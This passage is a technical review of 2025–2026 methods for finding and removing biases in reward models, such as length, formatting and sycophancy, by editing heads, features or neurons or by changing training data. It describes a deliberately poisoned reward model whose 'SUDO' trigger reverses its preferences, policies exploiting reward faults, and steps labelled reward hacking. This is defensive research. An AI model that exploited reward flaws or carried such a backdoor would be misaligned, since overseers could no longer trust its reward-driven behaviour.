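### Starting from the model's mistakes

Unlike all these edits, which start with a bias that someone has named, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed answer to a sound one. The examples come from law and compliance, with flaws such as invented authorities or missing caveats. For each type of flaw, the method averages the difference between the hidden states of the flawed and sound answers across these pairs. It then removes all the resulting directions from w_r at once.

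The flawed answer scores higher in every fooled pair, so the average difference must point towards higher reward. At α = 1, the edit reduces the average gap for each type of flaw to zero. For the sound answers to win on average, α has to exceed 1, and the researchers chose strengths from 1.1 to 2.5 for their eight reward models. Accuracy on new pairs with the targeted types of flaw rose by an average of 21.1 points according to the paper's summary, although its per-model figures average nearer 24. HARVE beat fine-tuning on the same examples in all eight models. The researchers did not train a policy on the edited scores.

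### BiasReducer: choosing edits for a new dataset

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) prepares one edit to remove each of seven named biases: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each new dataset, the method automatically selects which edits to apply.

The first stage trains a network similar to an SAE on the difference between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers. BiasReducer reserves one coordinate for each attribute, rather than naming features afterwards, and trains it to follow a measurement of the text, such as the difference in word count. For most attributes, it also uses rewritten answers to train the coordinate to move in the right direction when the attribute increases. Another coordinate captures the changes that rewriting causes regardless of the rewrite's purpose. On held-out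 pairs, the average correlation between a coordinate and its attribute was 0.55, against 0.26 for the best-matching features of an ordinary SAE.

The second stage turns each coordinate into an edit. Writing z_a(h) for the coordinate's activation on an answer, the method computes

C_a = Cov( h, z_a(h) )

w_a(λ) = w_r − λ · [ (w_r · C_a) / (C_a · C_a) ] · C_a

C_a is the direction in which hidden states tend to move as the attribute increases. The second line is the same null-space projection as before, with C_a scaled to length 1 replacing p and λ replacing α. At λ = 1, the edited reward has zero covariance with the coordinate on the original data. For each attribute, BiasReducer tries twelve strengths from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points.

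The gains depend more on which vector is used than on the attribute it is labelled with. When Liu and colleagues replaced C_a with the vector that their decoder uses for the same coordinate, the average gains shrank to about half a point. This may be because C_a also captures whatever usually accompanies the attribute in the data, which makes the edit stronger but less specific. For example, if long answers in the training pairs also tend to be careful, C_a will partly represent carefulness as well as length.

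For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes twice without using data on which answers people preferred, once by the covariance between the original reward and the attribute's coordinate, and once by the average change in score that the edit would cause. The attribute with the lowest sum of ranks comes first. One version applies only that attribute's edit, and another combines up to four edits, as long as the total loss on the original preference pairs stays within 2 points. With 100 answer pairs per subset of one benchmark, the method ranked the same attribute first as it did with the full data in 89% of trials.

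Neither ranking can show that the dependence is a mistake, so the length edit will also rank highly where people have good reasons to prefer longer answers.

### Gains over retraining

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three sets of comparisons. Their two retraining baselines continue the training of the finished reward models, one with an adaptation of RRM, a data-augmentation method, and the other with answers rewritten to vary the seven attributes. The figures are average percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

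| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| RRM-style retraining | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| Retraining on rewritten answers | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| Same edit for every dataset | 59.1 | 42.9 | 68.0 |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

The full method gains 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points and has the best average on every benchmark, although RRM-style retraining beats it on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. But BiasReducer has an advantage over both baselines because its edits are chosen using the benchmark's answers (without the labels). On JudgeBiasBench, the edits are chosen separately for each of seven subsets, most of which concentrate on a single bias. The fourth row gives a fairer comparison because it uses a fixed edit, the one that did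 best on the original training source. This edit still beats both kinds of retraining on the first two benchmarks but does worse than either on JudgeBiasBench.

Scores on the first two benchmarks don't show whether an edit removed a bias or reversed it. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, people preferred the shorter answer, so a program that always picked the shorter one would score 100%. Similarly, the better answer in RM-Bench-Hard always has the plainer style. With Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the five reward models, removing the chosen attribute at λ = 1 gained 4.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict, while using the strength that BiasReducer selected gained 16.4. In the multi-edit version for that model and benchmark, the length edit has a strength of 1.5, which leaves a dependence half the original size in the opposite direction. The 2-point cap on lost accuracy limits such overcorrection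 on ordinary pairs, but a direct test would need pairs in which the longer answer is better.

### Selecting answers and training a policy with the edited head

Liu and colleagues then used an edited reward model, the 7-billion-parameter RM-Mistral, to select answers and train policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. In best-of-256 selection from Qwen3-4B's answers, the multi-edit version cut the share of needlessly verbose choices from 65% to 59% and the average length from 265 to 228 words. Quality hardly changed (4.97 out of 10 against 4.96). With Llama-3.2-3B, verbosity fell from 74% to 62% and quality rose slightly, from 4.43 to 4.49.

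They then trained both policies with GRPO, using identical settings for the original and edited rewards, and compared their answers to 100 new prompts:

| Policy | Reward used | Quality (1–10) | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
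| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training on the original reward made both policies wordier, and the edit prevented most or all of this increase without lowering quality. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the policies could have learned to exploit any faults left in the edited reward. The sycophancy results are less certain, since the difference for Qwen3-4B is only four answers out of 100. RM-Mistral was also a favourable choice for this test, because it had the largest gains of the five models on Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench. The judge's instructions also covered unsupported confidence, but the published results omit it, even though Lamparth and colleagues warn that removing one bias can push a policy towards a correlated one.

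## Suppressing features and neurons inside the network

An edit to the reward head acts on a hidden state in which the network has already mixed formatting, length and quality. Editing an earlier layer could remove a formatting or length cue before later layers combine it with the content, but a researcher then has to rerun those layers to find out how the edit changes the score.

### Setting ten formatting features to zero

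*SteerRM* (March 2026) targets Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for bold type, headings and lists. GPT-4.1 mini wrote Markdown answers to questions about code, maths, reasoning and everyday topics, then removed the markup without changing the words. Filtering left 500 pairs of answers.

The method runs both versions through the reward model and encodes the hidden states with SAEs that other researchers had trained on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, it averages the activation over the tokens and subtracts the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. A feature's strength is the mean of this difference over all pairs, and a low variance means that the feature is stable. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, the method ranks features by

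score = strength / ( variance + ε )

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This ratio rewards consistency heavily. A feature with strength 0.9 and variance 0.3 scores about 3, while one with strength 0.2 and variance 0.01 scores about 20.

The list contains the ten highest-ranked features. When the reward model scores an answer, the method encodes the hidden state, sets the listed features to zero and passes the decoder's reconstruction to the next layer. This adds 10–15% overhead to scoring.

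The main test was RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. In the Hard split the wrong answer has the better formatting, in the Easy split the right one does, and in the Normal split they match. These are average accuracies over six Llama-based reward models:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
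| Direct activation suppression | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

Gains on the Hard split range from 3.4 to 10.3 points and average 7.3. Some loss on the Easy split is unavoidable, because the unedited models made some of their correct choices there based on formatting. The Normal split is the best test of damage from the edit, and every model lost between 0.2 and 2.2 points on it. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the edit is most useful where a policy often produces well-formatted wrong answers.

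Part of the effect may come from reconstructing the hidden state rather than from zeroing the ten features. In the layers the method uses, reconstruction changes the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 even when no features are zeroed, and the researchers give no accuracy figures for that condition. The features still seem to matter, because accuracy on the three splits converges as the number of zeroed features rises from 5 to 50. Subtracting only the ten features' contributions from the original hidden state would avoid the problem.

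The gain also depends on the number of pairs. Skywork improved by only 1.4 points on the Hard split with 100 pairs, compared with 9.2 points with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000.

### Whether the autoencoder was necessary

Direct activation suppression doesn't use an SAE. It averages the difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain answers at each target layer, then subtracts that vector from the hidden states of every answer. Because this severely reduces general accuracy, *SteerRM* concludes that sparse decomposition is "a prerequisite for effective debiasing".

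The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Direct suppression subtracts the full vector even from plain answers, which have no formatting to remove. The residual stream also carries each subtraction forward, so edits at successive layers repeatedly remove much of the same difference. Skywork's accuracy fell to 20.8% on the Easy split and rose to 81.5% on the Hard split, as expected if the edit had overshot and made the model prefer plain answers.

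Projection at a single layer would be a fairer baseline, since it removes only as much of a direction as each answer contains. When Fein and colleagues projected out several bias directions at the last hidden state, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

### What borrowed autoencoders can't reach

Most of the 100 highest-ranked formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, which makes sense because markup is visible in the tokens themselves. One feature in layer 3 responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type, although its automatic label is about "sections highlighting key features". The search covered only layers 0 to 9 of 32, so it doesn't rule out that formatting features are also common in later layers.

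The researchers stopped there because the borrowed SAEs fit badly beyond layer 9, where reconstruction error rises by orders of magnitude and the effect of reconstruction on the reward becomes erratic. They think reward training changes later layers more than early ones, so SAEs trained on the base model no longer fit them.

However, the SAEs reconstructed both models' hidden states about equally well, which complicates this explanation. If the error rises with depth in both models, something other than reward training must be part of the cause. For example, hidden states tend to get larger with depth, which raises the absolute error even if the relative fit stays the same.

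Whatever the cause, the method can't edit the later two-thirds of the network. In Nadaf's readings, Skywork's preference appears along w_r only around layer 29. Recognising that a response agrees with a mistaken user takes far more context than recognising bold type, so features for it probably form after layer 3 and perhaps after layer 9.

Politeness was the only feature tested other than formatting. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 maths and coding problems lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. That gain is only ten problems, and stock phrases, like markup, are easy to detect from a few tokens.

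A list of features also transfers imperfectly between models. When the researchers suppressed Skywork's ten features in the other five reward models, accuracy on the Hard split rose in all five, but overall accuracy fell in four. In the Tulu reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% while Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. With Tulu's own ten features, Easy accuracy fell only to 86.4%. Two models can evidently share a feature but depend on it to very different degrees.

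### Holding neurons at their median

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) edits neurons instead of SAE features. Its method, CIRM, covers five cues that a program can measure: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of answer tokens that also appear in the prompt.

CIRM treats an answer x as affecting the reward by two routes, one through a set of bias neurons m(x) and the other through the rest of the network. An ordinary comparison of two answers measures the total effect:

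TE = r( x₁, m(x₁) ) − r( x₂, m(x₂) )

CIRM instead holds the bias neurons at fixed values m* for both answers, which gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE = r( x₁, m* ) − r( x₂, m* )

Suppose a reward is the sum of a content score and half the activation of one length neuron. A short correct answer has a content score of 2.0 and an activation of 0, so its reward is 2.0. A long wrong answer has a content score of 1.5 and an activation of 2, so its reward is 2.5. The total effect is the correct answer's reward minus the wrong answer's, or −0.5, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Holding the neuron at 1 for both answers changes the rewards to 2.5 and 2.0. The direct effect is the new difference, 0.5, so the correct answer gets the higher reward.

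To find the neurons, the researchers took 500 examples from RewardBench and computed the rank correlation between each neuron's activation at the last token and the amount of each cue. For each cue, they kept the k neurons with the most positive correlations and the k with the most negative, and set m* to each neuron's median activation. Each cue has its own k, and the researchers tuned all five values together on the same examples. The edit covers 21,500 neurons (1.7%) in GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, and 1,900 (0.085%) in the larger FsfairX.

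This procedure isolates the direct effect only if the chosen neurons encode the cue but no useful information, and no other neurons encode the cue. Correlation can't establish either condition. A neuron that tracks length may also track thoroughness, and the other 99.9% of FsfairX's neurons may still encode length.

CIRM has small effects on the benchmarks. It raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0% when the better answer was shorter and from 95.1% to 95.3% when it was longer, so the 17-point gap remained. A simple penalty on character count raised the first figure to 85.1% and lowered the second to 93.5%. On RM-Bench's Hard split, CIRM gained 1.9 points with GRM and lost 0.8 with FsfairX. The researchers emphasise that CIRM avoids trade-offs between biased and unbiased pairs, but with FsfairX this is largely because the edit changes so little.

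The downstream results look better. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models on these pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval, a judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

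| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, before → after | Plain win rate, before → after | MT-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 37.5 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 50.1 | 7.45 → 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.8 → 39.5 | 49.7 → 51.2 | 7.64 → 7.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 58.8 → 59.2 | 57.2 → 56.6 | 8.01 → 7.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.3 → 57.8 | 58.6 → 60.5 | 8.07 → 8.15 |

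The length-controlled win rate rose in all four settings, to about the level of a 70-billion-parameter reward model (40.6 for Llama and 59.0 for Gemma). But the FsfairX gains probably didn't come from removing bias. The edited FsfairX preferred the longer answer in 63.4% of its pairs, compared with 63.2% before the edit, and its preference for bold text rose slightly.

Chance may explain part of these gains. When the researchers left the 100 exclamation-mark neurons out of the FsfairX edit, Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 39.5 to 37.1, below the result with no edit. Such a large change from so few neurons suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, and the paper gives only one figure per setting. Llama's 4.4-point gain with GRM is stronger evidence, because the edited GRM did choose the longer answer less often (51.7% against 54.9%).

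In both reward models, most of the bias neurons were in early layers. CIRM searched the whole network, so this result supports SteerRM's finding about formatting. However, a neuron's correlation with a cue doesn't show that the neuron affects the score.

### Scores that flip when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (ICML 2026) looks for fragile judgements instead of a named cue. A reward model is unstable on a pair if it ranks the two answers correctly but reverses its preference after a change that preserves the answers' meaning and people's preference between them.

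The researchers made three kinds of change. The first was the GPT-4o rewording described earlier, which targeted the most influential parts of both answers. The second added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users," to the worse one. The third inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt. Other researchers had deliberately trained a reward model on poisoned data so that this word reverses its preferences.

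Rewording flipped the ranking of 41% of the HH dataset pairs that Skywork-Llama first ranked correctly, and the added sentences flipped 36%. The trigger word flipped 92.5% of such pairs in the poisoned model.

The researchers assume that people's preferences stay the same when a reply is reworded, but they don't report asking anyone. One reworded reply to a person who drinks to feel better begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". Many people would find this less tactful than the original, so some of the flips may be reasonable.

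To find the features responsible, the researchers compared average SAE activations at layer 12 on changed and original answers. They blamed the 200 features whose activation rose most. The first mitigation, feature steering, reduces these features to almost zero and passes on the reconstructed hidden state. The second, residual correction, leaves the network alone and trains a small linear layer on all the SAE features. Its output c(x, y) is added to the original score:

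R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + c(x, y)

Training pushes flipped pairs back into the right order and penalises any correction to the original pairs. The table shows the percentage of flipped HH pairs that each mitigation restored, and the percentage of original pairs that the model still ranked correctly:

| Reward model and change | Restored by steering | Restored by correction | Still correct, steering | Still correct, correction |
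|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama, rewording | 29.5 | 20.5 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Skywork-Llama, added sentences | 25.2 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 96.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen, rewording | 44.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 | 93.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen, added sentences | 60.5 | 95.2 | 74.8 | 93.9 |
| Poisoned model, rewording | 35.4 | 26.6 | 84.8 | 98.1 |
| Poisoned model, trigger word | 95.1 | 21.3 | 95.6 | 97.7 |

Correction works well against added sentences, and it still restored 68.7% of the flips in Skywork-Llama on sentences absent from its training data. It mostly fails on the trigger word, probably because "SUDO" is in the prompt that both answers share, so a nearly linear correction adds about the same amount to both scores, which cancels when they are compared. On TruthfulQA, however, correction restored 91.5% of the trigger flips, so it must have learned some other difference between right and wrong answers there.

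Neither method does much to correct errors caused by rewording in these three models, and the blamed features may not be the cause. In the poisoned model, suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8% of the reworded pairs, while suppressing the blamed ones restored 35.4%. For the trigger word, random features restored 14.1% and the blamed ones 95.1%. GPT-4o stopped rewording as soon as the preference flipped, which would leave many of the wrong answers only slightly ahead, so almost any disturbance could push some pairs back.

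A further test shows that the detector described earlier had partly learned GPT-4o's style. Its accuracy on Skywork-Llama fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording.

Steering can also seriously reduce accuracy elsewhere. Skywork-Qwen's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0% to 59.6% with the rewording features suppressed and to 57.9% with the added-sentence features suppressed. The two sets of features were selected separately, so the similar losses suggest that the reconstruction causes most of the harm.

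The SAE's training text fits this explanation because it came from the harmlessness part of HH (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation*). Suppressing the rewording features raised Skywork-Qwen's accuracy on safety questions slightly, from 92.0% to 93.1%, but lowered its accuracy on maths from 73.2% to 37.2%. Correction, which never alters the hidden state, kept overall accuracy within half a point of the original in the same two tests.

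### Averaging over a feature when scoring reasoning steps

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A search algorithm extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so one overrated step can lead it to a wrong answer. In the appendix to their 2025 preprint, Song and colleagues report overrated steps in 49.5% of all wrong solutions.

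They explain the overrating as confounding. In their causal model, a stylistic pattern Z, such as a stock phrase, influences both how solutions are written and how annotators label them. A reward model trained on those labels learns to reward the phrase. The standard remedy in causal inference is backdoor adjustment, which averages over Z according to how common each value is:

E[ Y | do(X) ] = Σ_z E[ Y | X, Z = z ] · P( Z = z )

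To apply this, the researchers train SAEs on the reward model's layers and label a step as reward hacking if it is wrong but scores highly. They select features whose average activation differs clearly between those steps and all others. They then divide a selected feature's observed activations into bins, set the feature to each bin's midpoint in turn, and record the reward model's score each time. The adjusted reward is the average of these scores, weighted by how often activations fall in each bin.

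Here is an invented case with three bins:

| Feature set to | Share of all steps | Score of a wrong step | Score of a sound step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The wrong step contains the phrase and has an activation of 2, so its original score is 0.90. The sound step has an activation of 0 and scores 0.65. After adjustment, the wrong step scores 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.58 and the sound one about 0.71, so the search now ranks the sound step higher.

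Accuracy rose for all six combinations of policy and reward model, on average from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. In one search, the score of a step that confused a triangle's area with its perimeter fell from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search reached the right answer. On average, the scores of wrong, high-scoring steps fell much less, by about 0.04. Editing random features hardly changed the scores, but the paper doesn't report how random edits affect accuracy.

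The causal argument is weaker than the formula makes it look. Backdoor adjustment applies to a confounder in the training data, but the reward model computes the SAE feature from the text, as it does the bias neurons in CIRM. Averaging over the feature's values is another way of holding it fixed, which helps only if the feature carries no information about correctness.

Feature selection compares wrong, high-scoring steps with all other steps, including low-scoring ones, so it may pick features that raise the scores of correct and wrong steps alike. Comparing the wrong steps with correct steps that score equally highly would be safer.

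The features may also be hard to interpret. At layer 16 of one reward model, about 3,600 features were active at once to represent a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, whereas SARM allowed at most 192. The labels are also somewhat doubtful. The preprint says one solution reaches a wrong answer through a sign error, but the printed solution has the correct sign and the correct answer, −256.

### Prior knowledge and side effects

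| Method | What the developer needs first | Side effects in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | A cue that someone can remove without changing the words | Up to 2.2 points lost on evenly formatted pairs |
| CIRM | A way to measure each cue, and labelled pairs for tuning | Small losses on some benchmarks |
| Feature steering | Examples of each kind of change | Up to 25 points lost on RewardBench 2 |
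| Residual correction | The same examples, with the correct order | Up to 15 points lost on original HH pairs |
| Causal Reward Adjustment | Wrong steps that score highly | Several scoring runs per step; no tests outside maths |

Liu and colleagues criticise earlier edits for applying a fixed correction to a bias that someone has to name in advance. SteerRM and CIRM have the same limitation. The other methods start from failures, but a developer still has to find them, and a policy may later exploit a different one. Labelling failures is fairly easy in maths, where a step is either valid or not, but much harder for advice or essays.

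For a cue as simple as formatting, a developer might do better to edit the reward head, which needs no SAE and adds no computation to scoring. The published gains on RM-Bench's hard pairs are similar, at 7.3 points for SteerRM and 8.3 for BiasReducer, but they come from different sets of reward models. A direct comparison would apply both edits to the same model and compare the gains at an equal loss of accuracy on the Normal split.

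## Choosing and writing training data from what the model reveals

A developer could change the training data and retrain the reward model, rather than edit the finished model to undo what it learned. They could drop misleading pairs, correct their labels or add new ones. The retrained model needs no extra computation when it scores an answer. But developers can also improve preference data without looking inside any model, so methods that use a model's internals have to produce better pairs to be worth using.

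### Dropping pairs by their safety features

*SAFER* tries this for safety. It turns Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion parameters into reward models, using about 102,000 safety comparisons. It then trains an SAE with 16,384 features on hidden states from three-quarters of the way through the network. The SAE is trained first on web text, then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data.

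For each feature i, they added up the activation over all chosen answers (h_i⁺) and over all rejected ones (h_i⁻), and computed

s_i = ( h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ ) / ( h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C )

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. For example, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4 when C = 100. The researchers took the features with the largest positive or negative scores and kept 32 that GPT-4o gave the top rating for relevance to safety. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human annotators more than 80% of the time in a check on 500 random features.

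The kept features then give every preference pair a score. Let Φ(y) be an answer's total activation on the features that favour chosen answers, minus its total on those that favour rejected ones. The pair's score is

Φ(y_c) / length(y_c) − Φ(y_r) / length(y_r)

A pair in which a refusal beats dangerous instructions scores high. A very low score suggests that the label favours the less safe answer.

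To test whether the features matter, the researchers reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. If the features were unrelated to safety, this would do no more harm than reversing the labels of random pairs. To improve the data, they removed the lowest-scoring pairs. They compared both changes with choosing pairs at random and choosing them by the gap between the original reward model's scores for the two responses. With unchanged data, the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench was 92.3% for safety and 89.4% for chat, and the larger model's was 94.9% and 89.1%.

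| Model and selection | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed | Safety, 4% removed | Chat, 4% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| 1B, reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| 1B, SAE features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |
| 3B, random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 3B, reward gap | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
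| 3B, SAE features | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Reversing about 500 pairs chosen by their features lowered safety accuracy by 8 to 9 points, while reversing random pairs barely lowered it. Chat accuracy stayed above 90% even with 5% of the pairs reversed, so the features can be used to find pairs from which the model learns about safety in particular.

The gains from removing pairs are much smaller. The table shows results for the best share of pairs to remove for both models. Averaged over the five shares tested, from 2% to 10%, feature-based removal gave accuracies of 93.5% and 95.8%, compared with 92.3% and 94.5% for random removal. That difference amounts to about nine of the benchmark's 740 safety pairs, and the paper gives no error bars. Using 16 features instead of 32 lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2 points when 2% of pairs were removed, which is more than the average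 gain over random removal.

Some of the paper's examples of low-scoring pairs have sensible labels. In one, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the rejected answer refuses to help with poisoning. The refusal activates the safety features, so the pair gets a negative score. Deleting many pairs like this would teach a reward model to favour needless refusals. Another low-scoring pair looks mislabelled, because the chosen answer explains how to misuse someone's personal information without getting caught. Having a person review the low-scoring pairs would be safer than deleting them automatically.

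This job may not need an SAE. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs directly, removing 4% of them by those scores gave the smaller model 92.6% on safety, against 94.2% with the SAE features. But reversing 5% of pairs by GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed safety accuracy and cut chat accuracy to 76.8%, so the scores probably reflected general quality. A fairer baseline would be to ask a language model which answer is safer, or to search for stock refusals.

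### Relabelling pairs with a separate model's features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analyses preference data without a reward model. The method converts both answers in a pair to embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), trains an SAE on the difference between them, and uses logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the annotators' choice. This separates the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. For example, if paired answers never differ in politeness, the labels can't show whether people value it.

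Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. Relabelling may work better than removing the examples because it teaches the opposite preference.

Features from a separate model describe what a reward model could learn from the data, which may differ from what a particular reward model learned. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork collection. Annotators mildly preferred jargon, choosing the answer that contained it 54.4% of the time when the other did not. Yet four reward models trained on the collection disagreed with people on more than half of the test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, usually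 by preferring the jargon. Someone analyzing only the dataset might have dismissed jargon as a minor issue, so examining the reward model itself could help in this case.

A feature's description can also be more convincing than it is useful. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used SAE features from a separate model to tag transcripts of an AI agent learning the board game Diplomacy. Three developers rated hypotheses about how the agent changed during training. They found hypotheses from a language model's summaries most helpful, but only 3 of 14 significantly improved another model's ability to tell early play from late play, compared with 26 of 29 hypotheses built from groups of SAE features.

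### Augmentation without looking inside

Three ordinary augmentation methods set the standard that an internal method has to beat:

| Method | New pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | An answer to the prompt and an answer to another prompt | The on-topic answer wins |
| RRM | Two answers to other prompts | Tie |
| CROME | An answer and a rewrite that is better or worse in one respect | The better version wins |
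| CROME | Two answers placed under an unrelated question | Tie |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | The chosen answer and the rejected answer rewritten to contain a cue | The chosen answer wins |

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds new training pairs from existing responses. If a user asks how to boil an egg, a short answer about eggs beats a long, well-formatted one about tax returns, and two answers about tax returns tie even if one is longer, so length and formatting alone no longer predict the winner. Liu, Xiong and colleagues added only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong or was unsure about, which expanded the training set from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

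The resulting model, which takes both answers as input and picks one, raised average RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In best-of-64 selection, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770. A policy trained with DPO on the model's choices improved from 33.5% to 52.5%. These are large gains, but the baseline was trained on less than a third as much data. RRM is also unlikely to fix sycophancy, because it only targets cues that don't depend on the prompt, and whether an answer agrees with the user does depend on it.

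CROME starts from the qualities that an answer should have. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to list such qualities, for example accuracy and relevance, and to rewrite answers so that one of them became better or worse. Rewriting for clarity may also make an answer longer, so CROME places the same two versions under an unrelated question as well. Clarity doesn't matter there but the length difference remains, and a tie label teaches the model to ignore it. For a score difference Δ, the loss on a tied pair is

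L_tie = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the methods on the same base model (Gemma-2-9B) and the same original comparisons. These are RewardBench accuracies for models with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss:

| Training data | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
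| Original pairs | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| With RRM pairs | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| With CROME pairs | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of CROME's lead over RRM comes from safety. In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice for 45.5% of prompts and RRM's for 22.0%, and the rest were ties. CROME benefits from Gemini's judgement about what makes an answer better, whereas RRM only rearranges existing data. The gain shrank but didn't disappear when the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the pairs.

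Counterfactual fine-tuning targets cues that someone has already identified. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it on length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given cue and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. After fine-tuning, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%, and average RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Training on the new pairs lowers the score for a cue whether or not the model overvalued it, so the developer first has to check whether the model favors the cue more than people do.

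### Finding the cues with a trained explainer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same kind of pair but finds the cues automatically. It trains a language model to explain a reward model's preferences. The method probes the reward model by changing answers and observing the scores, without reading hidden states, features or any other internal component.

The explainer is a language model. Given two answers and which one the reward model scored higher, it proposes reasons for the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." Another language model then adds that property to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. He et al. use DPO to train the explainer to favor explanations that pass.

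With a four-billion-parameter explainer and the FsfairX reward model, this training raised the pass rate from 32.3% to 48.4%. GPT-4o's pass rate was 35.6%. The test is lenient because a change of any size counts. If both scores moved at random, a quarter of explanations would pass.

To find biases, the researchers ran the explainer on 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept explanations that passed the test and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered these explanations. For RM-Mistral, this left six cues, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's details and adding precise uncertainty ranges.

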